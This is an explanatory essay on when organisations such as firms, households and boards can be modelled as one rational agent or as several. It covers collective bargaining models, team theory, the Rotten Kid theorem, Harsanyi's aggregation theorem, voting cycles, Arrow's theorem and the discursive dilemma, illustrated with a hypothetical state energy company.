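# When should an organisation be modelled as one agent, and when as several?

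## What does it mean to treat an organisation as one agent?

Companies, governments, universities and armies consist of many people, but we often talk about each of them as if it were one person who wants things, believes things and makes choices. We say that an oil company wants a licence, or that a government believes its neighbour is bluffing. Economists and political scientists often do the same in their theories. In a one-agent model, they give the whole organisation one set of preferences and one set of beliefs, then work out what a sensible individual with those preferences and beliefs would do. The alternative is to split the organisation into parts, such as divisions, factions, offices or individual people, and give each part its own goals. A part modelled in this way is called a subagent.

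In political science and strategy research (the study of why some firms do better than others), the one-agent model is called the unitary actor assumption. In *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, Csaszar and Eklund (2026) find it in most of the main theories of strategy, and in ordinary sentences such as Michael Porter's "a firm seeks to be unique in its industry". They also describe opposition to it from Richard Cyert and James March, who argued in 1963 that a firm's decisions come out of negotiation and compromise among managers, employees, shareholders and others, so a theory that treats the firm as a black box leaves out the conflict behind its behaviour.

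In a hypothetical example, a state owns an energy company run by a chief executive. The company's production division builds and operates power plants, and its safety division inspects them and can delay new ones. A ministry supervises the company, appoints the chief executive and approves the budget. A newspaper reports that "the company wants to expand". The meaning and truth of that claim depend on how the reader models the company.

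### The basic vocabulary

The philosopher Pettit (2023) describes an agent as a system that acts to bring about its goals. It also needs some picture of its surroundings so that it can choose actions that serve those goals. A chief executive who orders a new plant because she expects demand to rise is therefore an agent, but the plant's cooling tower is not.

An agent's preferences are its ranking of the options. For example, the production division prefers building two plants to one, and one to none. A utility function gives each option a score, so that the agent chooses the option with the highest score. Scores of 10 for two plants, 6 for one and 0 for none reproduce the division's ranking, but so do 3, 2 and 1. The gaps between the scores matter when outcomes are uncertain, because the agent then chooses the option with the highest expected score, the average weighted by probability. With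 scores of 10, 6 and 0, the division prefers one plant for certain (6) to a coin toss between two plants and none (5).

A game is a situation in which each decision-maker's result depends on what the others do, and the decision-makers are called players. In *A course in game theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) allow a player to be either an individual or a group of individuals making a decision. The analyst therefore has to decide whether to count the energy company as one player or four. It would be natural to count one in an auction for a gas field and several in the company's own budget round.

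*Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) defines a Nash equilibrium as a list of actions, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing its own action while the others keep to theirs. Suppose that the production and safety divisions each send the ministry a budget request, either modest or inflated. If both are modest, each division gets a payoff of 2. If only one inflates, it takes money from the other and gets 3, leaving the other with 0. If both inflate, the ministry borrows to satisfy them, interest payments reduce both budgets, and each gets 1. Whatever the other division does, a division gets one point more by inflating (3 against 2, or 1 against 0), so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to inflate. These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative would make one member better off and none worse off. Mutual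 inflation is not Pareto efficient, because both divisions would be better off if both made modest requests.

### Four models of the same company

The one-agent model gives the energy company a single utility function. Economists have done this with firms since Augustin Cournot's theory of competition between a few large producers, published in 1838. In the version that Osborne presents, firm *i* chooses an output *q*ᵢ and receives the profit

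*q*ᵢ · *P*(*q*₁ + … + *q*ₙ) − *C*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ),

where *P* is the market price at the industry's total output and *C*ᵢ is the firm's cost. Divisions and managers appear nowhere in the formula. On this model "the company wants to expand" is true if the company's utility function ranks more capacity above less, given present prices and costs.

Much of the careful comparison between this model and its rivals comes from research on households, which Chiappori and Mazzocco (2017) survey in *Static and Intertemporal Household Decisions*. They point out that if a household has one fixed utility function, a welfare payment must have the same effect whether the wife or the husband receives it, because only the total matters. Likewise, if the energy company is one agent, its plans can't depend on whether the ministry pays a subsidy to the production division or to the safety division. They also report the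 objection in principle that individuals have preferences and groups do not, so anyone who speaks of a group's preferences must explain how these arise from the members' preferences and some way of deciding.

The collective model is one such account, in which members have different preferences but bargain to reach a Pareto efficient decision. Each member's weight represents its bargaining power. Suppose the two divisions score the options as follows.

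| New plants | Production | Safety | Average at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| One | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Two | 10 | 0 | 5 |

All three options are efficient, because the divisions rank them in opposite orders and any change hurts one of them. (Efficiency does rule out waste, such as paying double for the same plant.) The company's choice among the three depends on the divisions' weights. At equal weights, it builds one plant. It builds two if production's weight rises above 7/11 (about 0.64), and none if that weight falls below a third. "The company wants to expand" is then true as a statement about a bargain between the divisions. It can become false without anyone changing their mind about power plants, for example if the ministry appoints a chief executive who listens more to the inspectors. Chiappori and Mazzocco use the term distribution factor for anything that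 shifts decision power without changing preferences or the budget.

In the non-cooperative model, each member does what is best for itself given what the others do, without any such bargain, and the analyst looks for a Nash equilibrium. In the budget game, for example, both divisions inflate their requests, the ministry borrows, and the company grows year after year. To an outsider the company looks bent on growth, although both divisions would prefer that neither had inflated its request. The newspaper's sentence holds only as an as-if claim, meaning that the company behaves as an agent with a taste for growth would, whatever happens inside it.

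There may also be no joint decision at all. Bond traders do not vote, bargain or take orders from a common office, though commentators often say that the bond market "wants" a smaller government deficit. In *Group Agency*, Shussett reports the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen's distinction between aggregative groups, which are collections of individuals with some property in common, and corporate groups, which have a structure and a decision procedure and remain the same group when members come and go. A mere collection also differs from players in a non-cooperative game. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of people whose fishing depends on pollution, which depends in turn on how much they all fish. In a competitive analysis each person takes the level of pollution as given, whereas in a game-theoretic one each considers the pollution that everyone's actions, including his own, will produce.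 The energy company would be a mere collection if the ministry had broken it up in all but name and left each plant manager to respond to the price of electricity. If the price rose, "the company wants to expand" would be shorthand for most managers adding capacity.

An observer who only counts new plants could see the same growth in all four cases, but the models make different predictions when circumstances change. A shift of power from one division to the other alters the bargain in the collective model but has no effect in the one-agent model. An enforceable agreement between the divisions to keep their requests modest would stop the growth in the non-cooperative model. An analyst can also use different models for different purposes. The forum post *Units of Action* suggests treating a firm as one agent when the subject is competition between firms, and its departments as separate agents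 when the subject is the firm itself. Political scientists know a related set of alternatives from Graham Allison's models of government.

### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) is the best-known philosophical defence of treating things as agents because doing so works. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance is to predict from the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that the system will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance is to treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe and desire, given its place in the world and its purpose. One then predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

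We might apply the procedure to the energy company as follows. The company has access to demand forecasts, so it believes that demand will rise. The state founded it to supply electricity, so it desires to meet that demand. We would then predict that it will apply for permission to build. This prediction is coarse and doesn't specify the site or month. Dennett thinks that this is normal and no great weakness. In chess, the stance seldom identifies the exact move an opponent will make, but it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

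The one-agent model is useful only when the analyst fixes the organisation's goals beforehand and those goals rule something out. Otherwise the stance is too easy to satisfy. A lectern could count as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and the prediction that it will stay put always comes true. Dennett argues that the stance adds nothing here, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. A commentator can do the same with the energy company, explaining its actions by a desire for growth if it builds plants and a desire for focus if it sells them. Desires made up after the event like this don't help predict what the company will do.

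Anyone may adopt the stance or decline it, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact, so agency on this view is not merely in the observer's mind. Robert Nozick challenged this by imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement particle by particle, without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett answers that they would miss something real. They could foresee the exact finger movements of a broker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not see that countless other movements, by other brokers, would have had the same effect on the market.

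He makes two further points that matter a good deal for organisations. First, the patterns are imperfect, and when a person is confused or self-deceived there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Second, one pattern does not exclude another. A company could be fairly predictable both as a single agent and as a set of rival divisions, in which case it is useful to know which description works better for the question at hand.

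### Four claims that people run together

Someone who defends the one-agent model may be claiming that it predicts what the organisation does, that it explains why, that the organisation really is an agent, or that what the organisation wants deserves moral weight. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

The most modest way to treat an organisation as one agent is to predict its choices as if a single person made them. Csaszar and Eklund show how little this requires. Suppose two managers each approve half of all proposals, independently of one another, and the company goes ahead only when both approve. It then accepts a quarter of proposals. We can work out what utility function would lead a single person to choose this way, and use it to forecast the company's choices. The function describes a hypothetical person who is more selective than either manager, rather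 than anyone who works at the company.

To explain the company's behaviour, the model must identify what the behaviour depends on. Suppose the energy company bids for every site on offer, as an agent that wanted growth would, but does so because the head of production receives a bonus for each bid. Treating the company as one agent that wants growth predicts its bids correctly only until the bonus is removed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* accepts that attributing attitudes to groups lets us predict and explain what they do, but adds that false attributions might also have explanatory power, as false theories sometimes do.

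For Dennett, any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. Others require more than reliable prediction before they accept group-agent realism, the view that some organisations are agents in their own right. *The Ontological and Moral Status of Organizations* (2015) argues that social entities count as distinct from their members if the most explanatory social science treats them as distinct. But it also argues that only individual humans could have rights and duties, even if the best theory regarded organisations as persons.

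Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, hold the less sweeping view that we owe organisations some, but not all, of what we owe to people. They imagine Goldman Sachs complaining to an electoral commissioner that corporations still lack the vote. The complaint is absurd, yet it seems quite possible to owe an organisation gratitude, or to be obliged to keep a promise to it. An economist who models the energy company as a single agent need not decide what we owe it. She can forecast its investments without supposing that the ministry would wrong the company by closing it.

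### Capable is not the same as united

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems. It is different from unity of goals, which means that the group pursues one consistent aim. We can easily take collective intelligence as a sign of unity because we tend to picture a successful organisation as a clever person.

The research on how organisations screen projects, which Csaszar and Eklund review, is mostly about capability rather than conflict. It generally assumes that members want the same thing, and studies how often they approve a bad project or reject a good one. Suppose both divisions of the energy company want only sound building sites, but each approves 80 per cent of the sound ones and, by mistake, 30 per cent of the unsound ones. If their errors are independent and both must agree, the company accepts 64 per cent of sound sites and 9 per cent of unsound ones. If either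 division can approve a site alone, the company accepts 96 per cent of sound sites and 51 per cent of unsound ones. Changing the rule changes which mistakes the company makes, even though its members' aims stay the same.

A company can solve very hard technical problems and still have no consistent policy on whether to grow. This could happen if its production and safety divisions both employ superb engineers, but production uses its engineers to get doubtful plants past inspection while safety uses its own to delay sound ones. Conversely, a company that builds on a bad site may be fully united and mistaken about the ground.

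## When do members' separate interests add up to one goal?

The divisions of the energy company disagree about how many plants to build, but the company may still choose as a single agent would. Economists and decision theorists have found several conditions under which it will: one member decides everything, all the members share a goal, the winners from a decision compensate the losers, or the members' utilities are combined with fixed weights.

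### One member decides

Suppose the chief executive makes every decision and the staff carry out her orders exactly. The company's choices are then her choices, so her utility function serves as the company's. In the collective model, her interests have all the weight, so nobody has to reconcile them with anyone else's.

Such a company is one agent only while she stays in office and her staff obey her, which real staff do imperfectly. Suppose she ranks the options as the production division does, and the ministry replaces her with someone who ranks them as the safety division does. The company then switches from building two plants to building none, and a utility function fitted to its earlier decisions no longer predicts what it will do.

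### A shared goal and scattered information

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams for organisations whose members share a goal but have different information. Basar (1985) notes in *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models* that the standard theory also assumes that, before receiving any private information, members agree on how likely events are.

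For example, suppose both divisions of the energy company care only about its profit. Only the production division knows whether demand will be high, and only the safety division knows whether the ground at a site is sound. Each has a 50% chance of being true, independent of the other. Ordering turbines costs 2 and preparing the site costs 2. The plant earns 20 if the company has done both, demand is high and the ground is sound. Otherwise it earns nothing. The divisions have to act before they can share what they know. Their best plan is for each to act only if its own news is good. The plant then earns 20 a quarter of the time and each division spends 2 half of the time, so the expected profit is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3.

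We can treat this team as one agent by imagining a coordinator who knows neither the demand nor the state of the ground. She lacks the facts needed to choose the right actions, but she can give each division a rule, such as "order turbines if demand is high". With two possible pieces of news and two possible actions, each division has four possible rules, so the coordinator faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem with 16 options, one for each pair of rules. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) extends the method to teams that act repeatedly and share part of what they learn. The coordinator then knows only what every member knows, and she gives each member a rule for using whatever else that member knows. According to *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021), a game among competing teams is equivalent to a game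 among their coordinators, which justifies counting a company as one player if its members share a goal.

A team like this will sometimes look divided. When demand is high and the ground is unsound, the company orders turbines for a site it never prepares. A planner who knew both facts would avoid the waste and could expect a profit of 4 instead of 3. So when departments work at cross purposes, this is only weak evidence that their members want different things.

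Sharing a goal doesn't guarantee that the members find the best rules, though. Preparing a site without ordering turbines, or ordering turbines without a prepared site, only loses money, so both divisions doing nothing is a Nash equilibrium, with a profit of zero. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) contrasts a person-by-person approach, which considers the problem from each member's point of view, with a designer's approach of working out the whole team's strategy before the team starts. A designer would never choose the idle equilibrium, but two divisions that each adjust to the other could remain there.

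The designer's task also grows very quickly. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), three members each have eight possible private observations and four possible actions. Each member therefore has 65,536 possible rules, and the coordinator must choose from about 280 trillion combinations. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

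People find even small cases difficult. *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory* describes an experiment in which sixty business and government executives recommended an information system for a hypothetical sugar plantation. Few made any calculations, and only ten per cent recommended the best design. A one-agent model that assumes the best rules will therefore overestimate how well many real teams perform, including some whose members agree completely.

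The assumption of a common goal is most plausible in small organisations with simple tasks. An early application, *Some Team Models of a Sales Organization*, dealt with a bakery's truck-driving salesmen, who visited grocery shops each day and had to decide how much bread to leave. Groves points out that in a large organisation, employees far down the hierarchy may have quite different objectives from the organisation's, particularly when its leaders can't monitor them. Robert Wilson showed in 1968 that even business partners who all want money need compatible attitudes to risk to agree on which ventures are better.

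Where the assumptions do hold, it makes no difference who leads. Basar notes that the best team decision is the same whether the members decide as equals or one of them dominates. (He also shows that this stops being true once members assign different probabilities to the same events.)

### Side payments

Members with different goals can reach the same result if they can pay one another. Suppose the company must choose between two projects. Project X is worth 8 to the production division and 1 to the safety division, and project Y is worth 3 to production and 7 to safety.

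If the divisions can't pay each other, the choice depends on which one is in charge, because production would pick X and safety would pick Y. If they can transfer money between their budgets, and one unit is worth the same to both, they end up with Y in either case. When production is in charge, it loses 5 by switching from X to Y, while safety gains 6. Any payment from safety between 5 and 6 leaves neither worse off, so production agrees to Y. When safety is in charge, it picks Y, and production won't pay it to switch. Safety would need at least 6 to accept X, which is worth only 5 more to production than Y.

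| Division in charge | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Production | X: production 8, safety 1 | Y: production 8 to 9, safety 1 to 2 |
| Safety | Y: production 3, safety 7 | Y: production 3, safety 7 |

Y is chosen whichever division has authority, because its total value is 10 and X's is 9. The division in charge can in effect sell the decision, and there is more to share under Y. Authority is still worth having, since production gets at least 8 when it is in charge and only 3 when it isn't.

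This suggests a test of whether the divisions have pooled their interests. If the ministry moves a decision from one division to the other and the company's choice of project changes, they have not. If the projects stay the same and only the budgets change, the company is acting like one agent that maximises the total. The test is informative only where the divisions would have chosen differently on their own. A company run by a dictator fails the test, even though a one-agent model fits it well between changes of leader.

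The result depends on payments being cheap and reliable. If administration takes a fifth of any transfer, production receives only 4.8 from safety's highest offer of 6. That is less than the 5 production would give up, so it goes back to choosing X. The deal can also fail if production doubts that safety will pay, or if safety conceals how much it wants Y.

### The Rotten Kid theorem

Much of this theory began with families. Paul Samuelson showed in 1956 that if a family keeps redistributing income among its members to maximise an agreed welfare function, its total purchases respond to prices and income as a single consumer's would. Gary Becker objected that Samuelson had not explained how the members come to agree on such a function. In 1974 he proposed a mechanism that needs no agreement, only a rich and caring head of the household who gives money to everyone else. He claimed that even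 selfish children will then act to maximise the family's total income, and called this the Rotten Kid theorem.

*The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) presents the argument as a two-stage game. The children first choose their actions, which determine the family's total income. The head then divides that income as he likes. If he gives something to every child and spends more on each as the family gets richer, each child's final consumption rises with the total. A child who wants more for herself therefore does best by making the total as large as possible.

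A chief executive who controls the budgets could play the same role. Suppose she gives each of the company's two divisions 1 out of every extra 3 the company earns, and keeps 1 for head office. The production division can lend its engineers to the safety division, which lowers production's earnings by 3 and raises safety's by 6. The company earns 3 more in total, so production's budget goes up by 1. Production therefore lends the engineers even though it doesn't care about safety.

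The theorem is fragile, however. Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, showed by examples that it is false without transferable utility, meaning that the head can move utility from one member to another at a fixed rate. The most general case in which the theorem works is one where each child's utility has the form

*u*ᵢ = *A*(*a*) · *x*ᵢ + *B*ᵢ(*a*),

where *a* is the list of everyone's actions, *x*ᵢ is what child *i* spends, and *B*ᵢ is how much *i* likes or dislikes the actions themselves. The factor *A* may depend on the actions but has to be the same for every child, so that once everyone has acted, an extra unit of money is worth the same to all of them. If *m*(*a*) is the family's income, the children's utilities then add up to *A*(*a*) · *m*(*a*) plus the sum of the *B*ᵢ(*a*). The children can change the size of this total but not the rate at which the head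 trades one child's utility against another's, so each of them wants the total to be large. The head's own preferences do not appear in it. A different head who also cared about everyone would split the money differently but induce the same actions, which is the same pattern as with side payments.

If *A* differs between the children, one of them may gain by reducing the family's income in a way that makes it cheaper for the parent to benefit her than her sibling. The production division might leave a plant half finished, because a little more money for production would then achieve a great deal. Bergstrom also cites work showing that the theorem fails when children can choose between spending now and later. A division that expects a rescue has reason to overspend this year. The theorem can also fail badly for large all-or-nothing choices, such as whether a family should move or have a child.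 For a company, the comparable choices would be mergers and closures, where we would most like to know whether its members share one goal.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In his 1955 theorem, John Harsanyi assumed that a group and each of its members rank risky options by expected utility, using the same probabilities. He also assumed that the group respects unanimity, meaning that it is indifferent between two options if all its members are, and prefers one to another if they all do. Under these assumptions, the group's utility function can be written as a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant, with no negative weights. The result does not require payments between members. Some weights may be zero. For example, if the chief executive decides alone, everyone else's weight is zero.

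The proof first uses unanimity, which requires the group to give two options the same score if every member gets the same expected utility from both. The group's score can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. A coin toss between two options gives each member the average of their expected utilities from the two, and the group's score for the toss must likewise be the average of its scores for the two options. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities preserves averages in this way.

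The energy company can act against both divisions' preferences if it instead scores each option by whichever division likes it less. Building no plants gives production 0 and safety 10, and building two gives them 10 and 0, so the company scores both options, and a coin toss between them, at 0. But each division expects 5 from the toss. If another plan gives each division 4 for certain, the company scores that plan at 4 and chooses it over the toss, although both divisions would rather have the toss.

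Harsanyi's theorem shows that if a group has a single goal, that goal must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. It does not show that any actual group has one, because Harsanyi assumed that the group maximises expected utility. Peter Diamond objected to that assumption in 1967. A fair-minded group might prefer tossing a coin between two members to favouring one of them, but if a weighted sum gives the same score to either member winning, it must also give that score to the coin toss.

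The theorem also does not fix the weights. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, show that a couple who maximise a weighted sum behave like one consumer if the weights are constant, or if the two partners' utilities are the same up to scale. In general the weights shift with prices and incomes, and the couple then does not behave like any single consumer. The energy company's building plans also change with its divisions' weights, so it acts as one agent only while the balance of power between them stays the same.

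Side payments remove this dependence. If money can move between the divisions one for one and production's weight is higher than safety's, the company can raise the weighted sum by shifting money to production until safety has none left. So if both divisions still have money to give at the maximum, their weights must be equal, and the company maximises the unweighted sum.

### A utility function recovered from votes

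Csaszar and Eklund take the members' utility functions and the voting rule as given, and work out the utility function of a single person who would approve the same projects. They don't ask when members' interests deserve to count as one goal. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule can satisfy a certain short list of reasonable conditions. They don't consider this an obstacle, because they are describing an actual rule rather than looking for an ideal one.

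Their method has three steps. A member who gives a project the score *u* does not always vote by it, because people judge with some error. Csaszar and Eklund use a standard model of such errors, in which the member approves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)). A score of 0 means an even chance of approval, 5 means about 99.3 per cent and −5 about 0.7 per cent. Next, they combine the members' probabilities according to the rule. If both of two members must approve, and their errors are independent, the two probabilities multiply. Finally, they find the score that would give a single person, with the same kind of error, the organisation's approval rate. For two members A and B who must both approve, it is

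*u* = −log(e^(−*u*_A) + e^(−*u*_B) + e^(−*u*_A − *u*_B)).

If both members must approve, the recovered score is close to the smallest of three numbers, *u*_A, *u*_B and their sum, and never more than log 3 (about 1.1) below it. The sum matters when both members dislike a project, because both are then likely to veto it. If one approval is enough, the recovered score is close to the largest of the three. For the two managers who each approve half of all proposals, both scores are 0, and the recovered score when both must approve is −1.1.

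Marketing researchers had usually assumed that a group's utility is the average of its members', but this result shows that common voting rules need not produce an average. It can also be used to predict how a divided group will choose. Csaszar and Eklund imagine an academic department in which one faction likes theoreticians and the other likes empiricists. If both factions must approve a candidate, the department behaves like a person who wants someone in between, and in their example even the most acceptable candidate is approved only about 20 per cent of the time.

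Csaszar and Eklund also conclude that requiring unanimity makes an organisation averse to risk and that letting any member approve makes it seek risk, more so as the number of members grows. In their example, member A scores a project with outcome *x* at 5 + *x*, and member B scores it at −5 + 3*x*. The organisation faces a bet that pays +10 or −10 with equal probability. When both must approve, the recovered score is about 15 for winning and −40 for losing, an average of −12.5. A sure loss of 2.5 also scores −12.5, so the bet's certainty equivalent (the guaranteed amount that is as good as the bet) is −2.5. When one approval is enough, the scores are 40 and −5, the average is 17.5, and the certainty equivalent is 4.4.

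### Voting on the bet itself

Recovering a utility function from an organisation's choices is weak evidence that the organisation is an agent. For yes-or-no choices with a fixed amount of error, such a function always exists, because any approval rate strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one score. Suppose a company approves 90 per cent of sites with odd registration numbers and 10 per cent of those with even ones. Its recovered scores are 2.2 and −2.2, and we could describe it as an agent that prefers odd numbers. But these scores only restate the approval rates, just as attributing beliefs to a lectern, in Dennett's example, only restates that it stays put. The scores become informative if they also predict something else, such as which of two sites the company picks when it can have only one.

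The bet is a prediction of this further kind, but it doesn't follow from the voting rule. Both members' scores rise in a straight line with *x*, so both are risk-neutral and value the bet as they would a sure outcome of 0. If they voted on the bet itself, they would treat it like any other project worth 0, so its certainty equivalent would be 0 under either rule. Csaszar and Eklund find risk attitudes in their example only because they apply the recovered function to winning and losing separately and then take the average.

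The two procedures require different minimum probabilities of winning before the organisation accepts the bet. The figures for a direct vote do not account for members' errors.

| | Both must approve | One approval is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered function, applied to each outcome | 73% | 11% |
| Members vote on the bet | 58% | 25% |

The voting rule still matters in a direct vote, but now because the members require different average outcomes. Member A accepts any project with an average outcome above −5, while B requires an average above about 1.7, though B is no more averse to risk than A. A project therefore needs an average above about 1.7 to pass under unanimity, but only above −5 under the looser rule.

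The recovered function is roughly a minimum or a maximum instead of a weighted sum, so by Harsanyi's theorem, someone who used it to evaluate bets would sometimes reject an option that every member prefers. Under unanimity, for example, a sure loss of 2 scores about −11, higher than the bet's −12.5, even though both A and B would rather take the bet.

Csaszar and Eklund do not consider a vote on the bet itself. They check that random error is too small to reverse their result and that rescaling the utilities preserves the difference between the two rules, but neither check addresses this problem. The same problem affects their model of two competing firms that choose how much to produce under uncertain demand. They find that output is highest when both firms let any one member approve. But they use the same two members as in the bet, and both rank levels of output by expected profit. If the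 members compared levels of output directly, they would agree on the one a risk-neutral firm would choose, and the voting rule would make no difference.

Their calculation would be right for a company that told a delegate to maximise the expected value of the recovered function. Unanimity might also make a company cautious in a more ordinary way if its members differ in how much they dislike risk, since the most risk-averse member can veto. Csaszar and Eklund propose laboratory experiments that would measure members' utility functions and compare them with the group's. These experiments could distinguish the two possibilities only if the groups voted on bets as well as on projects with known outcomes.

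## How can consistent members make an inconsistent organisation?

When a company only accepts or rejects one project at a time, some utility function will always fit its approval rates. Once it has to choose among several options, take positions on connected questions, or make plans and keep to them, there may be no utility function that fits its behaviour, and the company can contradict itself even if every member is consistent.

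### Voting in a circle

Suppose the energy company has a board of three directors, who choose the fuel for the next plant by majority vote.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gas | Nuclear | Wind |
| B | Nuclear | Wind | Gas |
| C | Wind | Gas | Nuclear |

Suppose a board of three members, A, B and C, decides by majority vote. A and C prefer gas to nuclear, A and B prefer nuclear to wind, and B and C prefer wind to gas. No utility function can represent the board's preferences, because gas would have to score higher than nuclear, nuclear higher than wind, and wind higher than gas. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) traces the study of such cycles back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the voting paradox in 1785.

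The chair can pick the winner by choosing the order of the votes. If the board first decides between gas and nuclear and then compares the winner with wind, gas wins the first vote and wind wins the second. Gas or nuclear would win instead if the chair left it until last. The result therefore depends on the order of the votes, so an observer can't infer from it that the company prefers wind.

The chair can still control the outcome when directors think ahead, but it is harder. If wind is held back, A can see that gas would then lose to wind, her last choice, while nuclear would beat it. She therefore votes for nuclear over gas, even though gas is her favourite, and the board chooses nuclear. A chair who wants wind would need to hold back gas instead.

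Consistent members can make an inconsistent organisation only when there are at least three options. List and Pettit's *Aggregating sets of judgments* cites Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, with only two options, majority voting is the only procedure that meets a few attractive conditions, such as giving every vote equal weight.

Kenneth Arrow wanted a rule that turns every possible combination of members' rankings of three or more options into a complete group ranking without cycles. He also required that the group prefer one option to another whenever all members do, and that its ranking of two options depend only on how members rank those two, a condition known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. He proved, in what is now called Arrow's theorem, that the only rule meeting all these conditions is a dictatorship, where one member's preference between any two options always becomes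 the group's.

The independence condition rules out points systems such as this one. Suppose five directors each give 2 points to their favourite fuel, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Three rank gas first, nuclear second and wind last, and two rank nuclear first, gas second and wind last. Gas wins by 8 points to 7. If those two directors now move wind above gas, gas drops to 6 points and nuclear wins, although no director has changed their ranking of gas against nuclear.

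Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, agrees with many others that it is an unfortunate idea to impose independence on every ethical method of combining preferences. A director who ranks wind between nuclear and gas may prefer nuclear to gas more strongly than one who ranks them next to each other, and independence prevents the group from using this clue. Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids Arrow's conclusion by using strength of preference directly. Under the points system, though, an analyst can't forecast the company's choice between gas and nuclear from the directors' views of those two fuels alone.

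Cycles also disappear if the directors' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged in a line so that each director likes them less and less as we move away from her favourite in either direction. The number of new plants is a natural case, since someone who wants two plants will usually prefer one to none. With an odd number of directors, the middle director's favourite then beats every alternative, and the majority's ranking has no cycles. The three fuels can't be arranged in such a line, because the middle option of the three couldn't be anyone's last choice, and each fuel is some director's last choice.

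The remedy is much less useful when options differ in more than one respect. If three divisions vote on how to split a budget, any split loses to another that takes one division's share and shares it between the other two. Jackson and Yariv credit Charles Plott and Richard McKelvey with showing, in the 1960s and 1970s, how serious this problem is when options have several dimensions.

### The discursive dilemma

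Yes-or-no votes can also produce contradictions if the questions are connected. Suppose the directors vote on three statements: *p*, that demand will rise by a tenth; *q*, that the company needs a new plant; and "if *p* then *q*", which is false only if *p* is true and *q* is false.

| | *p* | If *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
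| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

B expects demand to rise but thinks the existing plants can cope. C doesn't expect demand to rise but thinks a rise would require a new plant. A, B and C each hold consistent views, but the board accepts that demand will rise and that a rise would require a new plant, while denying that it needs one.

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example from their work, in which a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Two of three judges find that there was a contract and two find a breach, but only one finds both. The defendant loses if the court votes on the two premises, and wins if it votes on liability. List and Pettit also describe an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether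 to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They will do so if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers doubts a different one of these premises, so a majority accepts each premise, but all three workers reject the sacrifice.

List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma and prove that it extends beyond majority voting. They place three conditions on a rule for combining judgments. Universal domain requires the rule to handle every combination of consistent individual views. Anonymity means it doesn't matter who holds which view. Systematicity means the rule treats all statements alike, so if the same people accept two statements, the group must accept both or neither. No rule that meets these conditions can guarantee that the group's views are complete (for each statement, the group accepts either it or its negation),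 consistent and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts).

We can see why from the board's votes. Anonymity and systematicity imply that whether the board accepts a proposition depends only on how many directors support it. Exactly two directors support each of *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and not-*q*, so the board must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three would be contradictory. If the board rejects them, completeness requires it to accept their negations, which include both *q* and the denial of "if *p* then *q*". That denial implies that *q* is false, so rejecting all three would be contradictory too.

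Boards can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the requirements. Under a premise-based procedure, the directors vote on *p* and on "if *p* then *q*", then accept what follows, so the company builds. This gives up systematicity, and for the safety measure it would impose a decision that every worker opposes. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the directors vote only on *q* and take no official position on the reasons, so the company doesn't build. This restores consistency but gives up completeness, and the board can't then explain its decision. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, adds that the board could keep the votes on *p* and *q* and overturn the majority on "if *p* then *q*". Directors may disagree about which statements are the premises, and whoever settles this has much the same power as a chair who sets the agenda.

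A board that never discusses its reasons can still contradict itself, because connected questions may arrive months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they must decide whether to cut other spending, and the majority's decision may contradict the earlier two. Pettit thinks that groups with a purpose must therefore keep their views consistent as a whole, and he argues from this that some groups are agents in their own right.

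Organisations can also appoint an authority to resolve contradictions, as companies implicitly do with their directors, or require more than a simple majority. With *k* connected statements, the group stays consistent if it accepts only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. For three statements, the threshold is two-thirds. Fewer than a third of members then reject each accepted statement, so at least one member accepts them all, and since her views are consistent, so are the group's. But a board of three would need unanimity to pass this threshold, and our directors would take no position on any of the statements.

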